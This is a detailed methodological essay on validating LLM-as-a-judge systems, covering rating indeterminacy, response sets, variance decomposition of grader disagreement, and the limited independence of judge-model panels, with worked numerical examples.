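In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) turned the argument into a statistical method for checking judge models. They compare forced choice, where the grader picks one option, with response sets, where the grader ticks every option that seems reasonable. For a yes-or-no criterion, the possible response sets are only yes, only no, and both.

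Their model of a human rating has three parts, which an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out in full:

1. People differ in which options they find reasonable. The vector $\theta$ gives the share of people who would consistently endorse each response set if they worked carefully.
2. People make careless errors, such as overlooking an option they would normally accept. The matrix $E$ gives the probability of each such slip.
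3. People who find several options reasonable have to pick one. The matrix $F$ gives the probability of each pick.

The shares of people who choose each option are then

$$O = F\,(E\,\theta)$$

$E$ resembles the confusion matrices of Dawid and Skene, but it describes departures from the grade each person would have given when grading carefully, rather than from a single true grade.

Suppose nobody makes careless errors, and the question is whether the bus essay is persuasive. If 40% of people find only "yes" reasonable, 40% find only "no" reasonable, and 20% find both reasonable and split evenly between them, then

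$$O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0.4 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

so half of the people say "yes". Now suppose Judge A, run many times on the essay, has exactly the same response sets in the same proportions, but picks "yes" nine times in ten when both seem reasonable. It says "yes" 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 58% of the time. Judge B never finds both reasonable, and its runs divide evenly between "only yes" and "only no" (all figures in %):

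| | Only yes | Only no | Both | Says "yes" if forced | Accepts "yes" | Accepts "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Judge A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| Judge B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Judge A reads the essay just as people do and Judge B doesn't, but forced-choice grading shows B matching people perfectly and A eight points off. This mistake could affect a decision. If the evaluator counts an essay as persuasive when at least 55% of readers would accept "yes", this essay passes by people's ratings and Judge A's, but fails by Judge B's.

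Hiring more graders wouldn't show how many people accept both answers. A thousand forced choices would estimate the 50% precisely, but that figure is consistent with 20% of people accepting both, or none, or all. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if graders make no careless errors, the response sets can be worked out from forced choices only if each option corresponds to exactly one response set. For a yes-or-no question, the evaluator can arrange this by adding "maybe" and telling graders to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. With five categories there are 31 possible response sets, so letting graders tick several boxes is easier.

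In the model, $E$ and $F$ are the same for every person, but this assumption is doubtful. A strict grader who can't decide between "partial" and "correct" will presumably choose "partial" more often than a lenient one. Forced choices would then depend partly on which graders the evaluator hired. This is another reason to ask for the whole response set.

### What happened when researchers chose a judge

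In the published study, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges chosen the usual way, by how well they matched people's forced choices, did as much as 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. The code page for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* gives an example in which the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth by forced choice.

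However, the researchers reconstructed the human response sets in these comparisons from forced choices in existing datasets, varying an assumption about what else people would have accepted. The earlier version of the paper shows how much the comparisons depend on that assumption. It used Civil Comments, a dataset in which people had rated online comments by choosing "very toxic", "toxic", or a third option that merged "not toxic" with "hard to say". The parameter $\beta$ is the probability that someone who chose the third option would also have accepted "toxic".

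Suppose 40% of people call a comment toxic and 60% choose the third option. With $\beta$ = 0, the comment falls below a 50% cut-off. With $\beta$ = 0.2, the share who would accept "toxic" is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 52%, so it counts as toxic. In the real data, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments, presumably because many comments were close to the cut-off.

Guerdan and colleagues then selected one of five judges by each method and measured how often it put a comment on the same side of the 50% cut-off as people did:

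| $\beta$ | Selected by forced-choice agreement | Selected by error on response sets | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The forced-choice method always selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At $\beta$ = 0.3, Sonnet did 34% worse than Mistral Small, which is the main result of the earlier version. But when $\beta$ was 0.2 or less, Sonnet was the best judge available, and the response-set method selected Mistral Small, which did much worse.

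Mistral Small's scores are also rather odd. It agreed with people on 6% of comments at $\beta$ = 0 and on all of them at $\beta$ = 0.4. Raising $\beta$ can only turn people's verdicts from "not toxic" to "toxic". If the judge's own verdicts stayed fixed, both it and the reconstructed people at $\beta$ = 0.4 must have called at least 94% of the comments toxic. By the same arithmetic, at least 78% of the comments counted as toxic at $\beta$ = 0.3. Mistral Small would suit a moderator who agrees that so many of the comments are toxic, but any other moderator would find that it blocks almost everything.

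The researchers defend values of 0.3 or more by citing the judges' own responses. When they asked the judges for response sets, the equivalent figure was 0.44 for Mistral Small and 0.32 for Sonnet, the two that best matched human ratings. But it was only 0.04 to 0.11 for the other three, and all five judges are models rather than people. The 11-task study is broader, and according to its code page, forced choice often ranked judges in the wrong order. It still relied on $\beta$, though, so the 31% is the worst result under an assumption about people, and the typical loss could be much smaller.

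According to the code page for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, collecting both kinds of rating from people for about 100 items is enough to reconstruct the rest reasonably well. An evaluator who can't collect those ratings can rank the judges under several values of $\beta$ and see whether the order changes.

The earlier paper also simulated rating tasks in which the true response sets were known. When each item received a single forced-choice rating, the resulting decision differed from the whole population's on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change, and one rating on a task with a "maybe" option worked as well as three on a task without it. Careless errors mattered less for choosing a judge, because every judge is compared against the same human ratings, but they could badly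 distort estimates of how common toxic outputs were.

These simulations probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary rubrics. They assumed that every split of people among the response sets was equally likely, so on average a third of people would accept both answers to a yes-or-no question. That share might be about right for a criterion like "is persuasive", but it is surely too high for "runs without errors".

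### Reporting the spread of grades

An evaluator who already has several forced choices per answer can at least publish how many graders gave each grade. Suppose ten people grade two bus essays on a scale where "wrong" is worth 0, "partial" 1 and "correct" 2. All ten call the first essay partial, while five call the second correct and five call it wrong. Both essays average 1, but a campaigner who needs to win over only half of the council should send the second.

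To compare a judge's spread of grades with people's, evaluators need a measure of distance between two distributions. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k P_k \log\frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

It gives different answers depending on which distribution comes first. With people as $P$ and the judge as $Q$, it heavily penalises a judge that hardly ever gives a grade that people often give. Reversed, it penalises a judge for using grades that people avoid. On the toxicity data at $\beta$ = 0, one direction selected Sonnet and the other selected Mistral Small. Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats both distributions alike by comparing each with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

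$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

It is their fallback for evaluators who have only forced-choice ratings. It still can't recover response sets, and it would rank Judge B above Judge A in the essay example.

Published agreement figures can hide large differences between individual ratings. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-examined the individual ratings behind three benchmarks for judges of software work. In one benchmark, six people had rated 400 commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to a change in code) from 0 to 4. All six gave the same rating to only 8.5% of the messages for how well they described the change, and to 21% for how well they explained the reason for it. On each question, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart for nearly half of the messages.

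He and colleagues argue that subjective criteria may have no single correct rating, but wide gaps between ratings don't prove it. Suppose every message has one true rating in the middle of the scale, and each person is independently one point too high 15% of the time and one point too low 15% of the time. The chance that six people make at least one error in each direction is 1 − 2 × 0.85⁶ + 0.7⁶, or 36%. Ordinary noise could therefore produce a large share of these gaps. Response sets would help to tell the difference. If the people who gave a 1 and a 3 would both have accepted a 2, they don't disagree much.

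Contested answers can also make comparisons between judges and people misleading. Suppose three people rate a code summary 2, 3 and 4, and the evaluator takes the median, 3, as the correct rating. A judge that gives every summary a 3 will match it exactly. Each person, compared with the median of the other two, is off by 1.5, 0 and 1.5 points. The judge looks better than the people, even though its rating may not depend on what the summary says.

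To test for this, He and colleagues removed one human rater at a time from the panel and treated that person as the judge. On code summaries where the remaining raters disagreed, the removed rater also seemed to beat the panel at judging content, as GPT-4-turbo had. Across all items, the best AI judge from each of the three original studies did worse than a human rater compared with the rest of the panel in the same way. Newer AI judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

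They recommend reporting results separately for answers with high, partial and low human agreement, with a human baseline for each group. This is a good compromise when a full distribution for every answer would overwhelm the reader. They also offer a single summary score, on which random grading scores 0 and human raters score 1. It gives contested items less weight, so the separate results are more useful to readers interested in those items.

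Individual ratings are useful for smaller studies too. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a judge model scored one-sentence interpretations of what teachers said in interviews. Some of its scores differed systematically from people's, particularly for non-literal and nuanced interpretations. Three people rated each of the 60 interpretations in the human sample. Their separate ratings, unlike their average, could show whether the judge disagreed with all three people or agreed with one of them.

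### Scores under several weightings

Sometimes graders agree about what an essay does well and disagree about how much it matters, as Diederich's schools of readers did. The evaluator can then keep one set of grades and publish the score under each school's weights. Suppose one bus essay gets 4 out of 5 for ideas and 2 for style, while another gets 2 for ideas and 5 for style:

| Weighting | Essay strong on ideas | Essay strong on style |
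|---|---|---|
| Ideas count double | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Equal weights | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| Style counts double | 2.67 | 4.00 |

Reporting the weighting at which the order changes is even more useful. Here the first essay ranks higher only if ideas carry more than 60% of the weight, and readers can decide whether ideas deserve that much.

Choosing different weights can settle only disagreements about how important each criterion is, but the speechwriters disagree about whether the essay meets one particular criterion.

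### Decisions and vague rubrics

Critics can fairly say that a distribution of grades only postpones the decision, since a hospital still has to buy one chatbot and a moderator still has to publish a comment or block it. Guerdan and colleagues address this by setting a threshold $\tau$ and counting an answer as having a property if at least that share of graders would accept the label. The evaluator still gets a yes or a no, but has to state how much dissent to tolerate. A filter for a children's website might block a comment if 20% of people would accept the label "toxic", while a forum for political argument might require 70%.

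Using a threshold still requires judgment. In the essay example, 60% of people accept "yes" and 60% accept "no", so with a threshold of 50% the essay counts as both persuasive and unpersuasive. The result depends on which label the evaluator applies the threshold to. As with category weights, it makes sense to fix both the label and the threshold before seeing any results.

Someone must also decide whose grades count. Guerdan and colleagues define response sets for a chosen population, such as the users in one region or a group of licensed radiologists. If most laypeople would accept "correct" for the haemophilia answer and hardly any physicians would, the result will depend on which group is asked, and the method provides no way to choose between them.

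The other worry is that a careless author can leave a rubric vague and call the resulting confusion a diversity of perspectives. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, an earlier workshop paper, identifies two causes of multiple correct answers that look a lot like bad drafting: an instruction that gives too little context, and a concept such as "stereotype" that nobody has defined properly. When a grader ticks both boxes, the response set looks the same whether the essay is finely balanced or the grader doesn't know what "persuasive" means.

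According to the code page for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, more context and better definitions can reduce the problem, and the method is meant to handle what remains. It seems right to clarify the task before using the method. The evaluator can specify the audience, ask a few graders again, and see whether fewer of them tick both boxes. If the share falls from 20% to 5%, the original wording was the reason most of those graders ticked both.

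Graders and judges could also tick every box to avoid thinking, and some measures would reward this. For example, coverage can measure whether the judge's grade is among those that enough people accept, so nearly any judge passes when people accept nearly everything. Squared error on the shares is harder to game. In the essay example, a judge that always ticks both boxes accepts each answer 100% of the time, against 60% for people, so its mean squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. Judge B's is 0.1² = 0.01, and Judge A's is zero.

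## How much disagreement comes from graders, criteria and answers

Competing explanations for why graders disagree predict different patterns in the grades. If graders differ mainly in severity, the same people should be strict about everything they grade. If bad criteria are the problem, graders should disagree far more often on some criteria than on others. If more than one grade can be right, disagreement should be concentrated on particular answers, and the same graders should take the same sides when they grade those answers again.

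### Splitting up the variation

Suppose two graders score two bus essays out of 10, one stirring and one full of costings. Here are two ways they might disagree:

| | Case 1: grader A | Case 1: grader B | Case 2: grader A | Case 2: grader B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stirring essay | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Costed essay | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The graders are two points apart on every essay in both cases. In case 1, B is always the stricter grader, so adding two points to B's scores would remove the disagreement. In case 2, both graders average 6, so adjusting for strictness would not reduce the disagreement.

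Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends this reasoning to many graders and answers. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains how to use it with judge models. In its simplest form, each grade is a sum of parts:

$$X_{ag} = \mu + \text{answer}_a + \text{grader}_g + \text{interaction}_{ag} + \text{noise}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and the interaction is grader $g$'s particular liking or dislike for answer $a$. The variance of the grades is the sum of the variances of the parts, so each part accounts for a percentage of the total. The answer's share is what the evaluator wants to measure, and the rest is disagreement or inconsistency. A larger version adds terms for criteria, prompts and so on.

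If each grader grades each answer only once, we can't separate the interaction between grader and answer from noise. Grader A may dislike the costed essay, or may have been tired. Anand (2026) made the same point about judge models in *Ask Which, Not How Good* and ran each judge three times.

### Physicians' grades on HealthBench

The largest human study, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), analysed 60,896 yes-or-no grades from 186 physicians. The grades covered 34 of HealthBench's consensus criteria and 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

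| Source | Variance in grades | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The first row suggests that modelling graders' severity would help little. A variance of 0.0043 is a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, so a physician who is stricter than about five-sixths of the others has a pass rate only 6.6 points below average. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the split rate by just 0.06 points.

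The criterion's 15.8% means that some criteria are harder to meet than others, which could be true even if the physicians never disagreed. When Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the disagreements instead of the grades, the criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variance, depending on the measure.

### What the other 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% residual as physicians' differing reactions to particular cases, plus inconsistency from one occasion to the next. But their regression has terms only for the physician and the criterion, so the residual also contains real differences between answers. If every physician agreed on every case and seven in ten answers met a certain criterion, the grades would still vary between passing and failing answers, and the regression would put all of that variation in the residual.

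A rough check separates the two. Physicians passed 77% of cases, so two grades drawn at random would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of the time. Two physicians grading the same case differed about 22.0% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore about

$$1 - \frac{0.220}{0.354} \approx 0.38$$

This means that about 38% of the variation in grades is common to physicians who grade the same case, and the other 62% is disagreement. Subtracting the criterion's share from the first figure and the physician's from the second gives:

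| Source | Share of variation in grades |
|---|---|
| Some criteria are easier to meet | 16% |
| Some answers are better | 22% |
| Some physicians are stricter | 2% |
| Other disagreement | 60% |

On these figures, severity accounts for about 4% of the disagreement. Most of the disagreement is still unexplained, as Borgohain and Mariathas say, but it makes up about 60% of the variation in grades, not 82%. The estimate is rough, partly because 94.1% of the cases had only two graders.

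The unexplained 60% could come from careless grading as well as from cases where several grades are right. No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't tell how much comes from each. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same biopsies twice and, for samples with atypical cells, agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians grading chatbots are similarly inconsistent, much of the 60% is noise.

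### Unclear criteria and missing context

A predictor of a yes-or-no outcome can be useful even if it explains little of the variance, so the criterion's 3.6–6.9% share is weaker evidence against repairing criteria than it looks. On the simplest measure of splits, the share was 3.9%, which implies that split rates vary between criteria with a standard deviation of about 8 points. Physicians might split 14% of the time on one criterion and 31% on another. If the rates follow a bell curve, improving every worse-than-average criterion to the average would lower the overall split rate by about 3 points, from 22.5% to 19%. That improvement would be worthwhile, but most of the splits would remain.

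Missing information in the conversation seems to matter more. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Split rate | Odds of a split, relative to none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

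Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in splits. Yet if the last group had split as rarely as the first, the sample would have had nearly a third fewer splits. The comparison doesn't appear to adjust for which criteria the physicians were applying, so some of the gap may come from the criteria.

This result favours repair, although what needs repair is often the task rather than the rubric. It also counts against the expectation that experts disagree most where the subject itself is unsettled. However, the physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, and two physicians who disagree about a treatment can easily agree that the answer mentioned its risks. The result also partly supports pluralists, since *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* lists too little context among the causes of multiple correct answers.

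Splits were also more common for middling answers. Physicians split on 1.9% of the cases in the top quality band, where the average pass rate was above 94%, and on 38.5% of those where it was below 50%. Some of this difference is built into the method, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the same grades that produced the splits, and an answer that nearly everyone passes can't produce many splits. When they left each case's own grades out of the quality measure, quality explained about 3% of the variation.

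*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) reports a similar pattern in physics exams. Four human graders had an intraclass correlation of 0.92 on seven students whose work was clearly good or clearly bad, and 0.28 on three students in the middle. The sample is tiny, and the measure exaggerates the contrast because it tends to be low for any group of students with similar ability.

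### Judge models differ more in severity

Judge models behave quite differently from the HealthBench physicians. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judge models score 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each. Every judge scored every essay, so the decomposition can separate the essay from the judge:

| Source | Share of variation in scores | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
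| Essays and exam questions | 60% | – |
| Judge's severity | 17% | 42% |
| Judge's reaction to particular essays or questions | 15% | 39% |
| Differences between runs | 8% | 19% |

The most lenient judge averaged 219 points more than the strictest on a scale of 0 to 1,000. On four sets of American school essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of 11 judges spanned 15–33% of it. A wider range is expected with more graders, but the standard deviation, which allows for this, was still 8 to 15 times as large for the judges.

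A severity model is therefore much more useful for a panel of judge models than for trained human graders. But its estimates may not hold when a judge's model version or the rubric's wording changes. Sunkavalli tested five changes of model version, which shifted severity by 19 to 133 points. Paraphrasing the rubric barely changed the judges' ranking by severity in Portuguese (Kendall's tau 0.89) but changed it considerably in English (0.56).

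The scales also partly explain the contrast between 42% for judges and 4% for physicians. Two graders who differ only in strictness still agree on clear cases, so yes-or-no grades hide some of the difference. For example, Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges grade research reports, and the judges split on 600 of 2,793 verdicts, 452 in one direction and 148 in the other. Counting "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, the average gap between the judges is (452 − 148)/2,793 = 0.109. The square of that gap is about 6% of the average squared gap, which is 600/2,793 = 0.215. Even if all 600 splits had gone the same way, the share would have been only 21%.

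Agreement between these two judges depended more on which system's reports they were grading than on the importance of the criterion. Kappa was 0.65 for the weakest of the three AI research systems, 0.50 for the middle one and 0.40 for the strongest. The lenient judge's average score was higher by 0.04 for the weakest system and by 0.12 and 0.15 for the other two, so subtracting one fixed number would not have aligned the judges.

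Judges can also be far stricter than people. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had machine-learning experts and three judge models check research plans against ten criteria per research goal. When most of the experts failed a criterion, the judges agreed 89–98% of the time. When most of the experts passed one, the judges agreed only 22–49% of the time. Working backwards from the figures for one of the two sets of plans gives these approximate pass rates:

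| Grader | Criteria passed |
|---|---|
| Majority of experts | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 29% |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 26% |

This may reflect a difference in the rules the two groups followed rather than in their severity. The experts tended to pass a criterion if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. Under the study's standard procedure, a judge fails a criterion if the relevant part of the plan breaks any of seven general guidelines, for example by being vague or needlessly expensive. A sentence explaining how to grade partial fulfilment might help more than a statistical adjustment for severity.

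The judges didn't agree very well with one another either (kappas of 0.37–0.42). They agreed better on whether a plan covered everything in the criterion (about 0.57–0.63) than on whether its reasoning was well justified (below 0.35).

### Variation between runs and between judges

A judge model's grades can vary between runs, but two studies found more variation between different judges. One judge's consistency over several runs, which evaluators sometimes take as evidence that its grades are reliable, therefore doesn't show that other judges would agree. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time at a temperature of 1, while different judges agreed 76% of the time. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found standard deviations of 0.043–0.054 across ten runs of one judge and 0.100–0.221 across three judges.

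But variation between runs is sometimes large. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran judges three times on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, and found a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.265 for Llama 3.1 and 0.507 for DeepSeek-R1. Lowering the temperature can reduce this variation. In Sunkavalli's study, a temperature of 0.7 caused 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge.

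Averaging more runs does nothing about differences between judges. Kishore demonstrates this with simulated scores for 120 short emails by learners of English. Repeated runs of one judge with one prompt had an alpha of about 0.93, which looks excellent. The reliability of a single score was only 0.74 once Kishore counted differences between prompts and between judges as error:

| Prompts | Judges | Runs | Scores per email | Reliability |
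|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |

Real judges will give different numbers, but the method can tell an evaluator where to spend the next call.

More questions can't replace more judges either. Anand analysed 350,000 judgments to find out how reliably judges separate the systems they grade. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, reliability approaches

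$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

where $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance between systems and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ is the variance of judges' leanings towards particular systems. A judge that likes one system's style will probably like it on every question. On MT-Bench, with a general rubric, this ceiling was 0.80 for six current judges. It fell to 0.60 after Anand added three more, one of them deliberately weak. When judges compared answers instead of scoring them, the ceiling was about 0.99, though that test had only 11 systems.

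Measurements of variation between runs can also be misleading. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated requests returned a stored copy of an earlier response, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating one prompt does not measure the effect of its wording. To measure that effect, the evaluator has to paraphrase the scoring instructions.

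### A design that would settle the question

The best test would be fully crossed: every grader grades every answer on every criterion, and does it all again some weeks later. Each explanation of disagreement would then have its own component:

| Large component | Likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | severity | adjust the grades |
| Grader and criterion together | graders read the criterion differently | reword it |
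| Grader and answer together, the same both times | graders judge the answer differently | keep both grades, or find out why |
| Difference between the two occasions | carelessness or noise | average more grades |

This design needn't require more grading than HealthBench did. Twenty physicians grading 150 answers on ten criteria, twice, would produce 60,000 grades. But 150 answers are far fewer than HealthBench covers, and all ten criteria must make sense for every answer. Criteria written for one task can't be used to grade answers to another, so a study of task-specific rubrics would have to repeat the design within each task.

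Sunkavalli's experiment comes close for judge models, but it decomposes total scores, so it can't show which criteria the judges interpreted differently. No study described here has done the equivalent with human graders.

Even a stable disagreement about particular answers would need interpreting. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three judge models graded Thai bar exam essays. Agreement (alpha) was at most 0.49 for every panel of three that included one particular examiner, and at least 0.63 for every panel that did not. That examiner's strictness came from one boundary between categories, which the marking regulations do not address, rather than from general severity. All six graders noticed the same legal provision in the contested answers but disagreed about which category it put those answers in. The paper calls this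 a legitimate difference of interpretation, while someone who favors repairing the criteria would add a sentence to the regulations.

An experiment could test that too. Before the second round of grading, the evaluator would clarify the criterion or supply the missing context for a random half of the answers, then check whether graders split less often on that half than on the other.

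## Whether graders who agree with one another are right

Evaluators who average several judges' scores, or who drop or reword contested criteria, treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. It is a good sign if the judges make different mistakes, but judges who make the same mistakes can agree perfectly and still be wrong.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Suppose $J$ judges grade an answer. Their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. The variance of their average error is

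$$\frac{\sigma^2}{J}\,\bigl(1+(J-1)\,r\bigr)$$

The average of $n$ independent judges has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\,r}$$

Five judges with $r$ = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. A hundred such judges are equivalent to only 1.98, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 2 here.

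*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured this correlation for nine judge models from seven developers. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority label from 100 people. On 1,000 such items, $r$ averaged 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. On the study's other three datasets, the equivalent was between 2.0 and 2.5.

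Choosing judges from different developers lowered the average correlation only slightly, to 0.39 from 0.44 for judges from the same developer. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Telling the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. One estimate for panels of ten people was 4.0 to 5.8. These tasks had fixed labels, so the figures for essays and research plans could differ.

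The effective number also doesn't reflect a constant error that all the judges share, because a correlation measures only whether errors rise and fall together. If every judge gives every bus essay one point too many, plus some random noise of its own, $r$ is zero, but the average is still one point too high however many judges there are.

### What a unanimous verdict is worth

The nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and were right on 90.9% of those. On the other 681, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was therefore evidence that a verdict was right, but much weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

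Adding judges can even make unanimity less trustworthy. Suppose 10% of photo programs have a fault that no judge notices, such as overwriting photos that share a file name. On the other programs, each judge independently gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time:

| Judges | Programs with a unanimous verdict | Unanimous verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 81% |
| 3 | 76% | 87% |
| 5 | 63% | 84% |
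| 9 | 45% | 78% |

A larger panel is unanimous less often on the programs it can judge, but it is still unanimously wrong on the programs that fool every judge. If an evaluator keeps only unanimous verdicts, mistakes will therefore make up a larger share of them as the panel grows. A majority vote avoids this problem, but it still gets the programs that fool every judge wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 90%.

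### Agreement with other judges and with people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared agreement among judges with agreement among people. Five judge models and three people graded 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. These are the average correlations for each kind of pair:

| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
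|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task as instructed | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Contains no made-up facts | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Uses acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |

On the last two criteria, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 66% and 58% of that level, compared with 88% on the first criterion. An evaluator who saw only the middle column could not tell that the judges and the people were responding to partly different things.

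Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the contrast to the first criterion having a checkable answer, while the other two are subjective. This is plausible, but their evidence includes only one checkable criterion, and it is odd to call made-up facts subjective. The judges may instead have known less than the raters about local conditions. In Bengali, the judges also agreed with one another much more than with people, but in Telugu the difference was small.

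Averaging the judges does bring them closer to people. If one judge's grades have correlation $c$ with the human grades, the average of the panel has a correlation of about

$$c\,\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $r$ is now the correlation between the judges' grades rather than between their errors. Mukherjee and colleagues measured each judge, and each person in turn, against the average of two other people. Their paper reports the results as angles, which convert to these correlations:

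| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (paper's estimate) | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task as instructed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Contains no made-up facts | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Uses acceptable language | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

They conclude that no panel of these judges, however large, would match a person on the two subjective criteria. That conclusion depends on their assumption that, beyond five judges, each extra judge adds a fixed fraction of what the previous one added. In the square-root formula, which reproduces the five-judge figures to within 0.02, the gains shrink more slowly. The formula gives limits of 0.49 for made-up facts, which is above the person's figure, and 0.42 for language, which is just below it. On either estimate, an unlimited number of these judges is roughly as useful as one more human rater.

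### Agreement about models and about single answers

In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026), Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 graded 32 language models on 100 writing tasks at 11 temperature settings, making 105,600 evaluations. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a mean rank correlation of 0.99, but they agreed less when scoring answers from the same model, where the correlation between two judges averaged 0.72. The intraclass correlation, which also counts differences in strictness as disagreement, averaged 0.67.

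Averaging alone can produce a gap like this. Suppose each judge's personal reactions to single answers have three times the variance of the real differences between models. Two judges' scores for single answers will correlate at 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, but their averages over 100 tasks will correlate at 1/(1 + 0.03) = 0.97. The models also differed widely, with average scores from 1.2 to 7.8 out of 10. The same judges might be good enough for a leaderboard of such models but too noisy to choose between two good bus essays. And if all three judges prefer one model's style, averaging over tasks preserves that preference, so even a correlation of 0.99 doesn't show that the ranking is right.

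Song and colleagues also tested how much of the agreement came from using the same rubric. For two of the models, each judge wrote its own rubric for every task, and agreement averaged 0.239. When the judges had to use the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria, agreement averaged 0.623. The increase is 62% of the final figure, and Song and colleagues attribute that share of the agreement to rubric structure.

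The paper calls this agreement artificial, which seems too harsh. If one teacher marks spelling and another marks ideas, their grades should differ. Giving them the same headings should bring the grades closer, which is part of a rubric's purpose. But an agreement figure describes the judges and the rubric together, so it may not hold under a different rubric.

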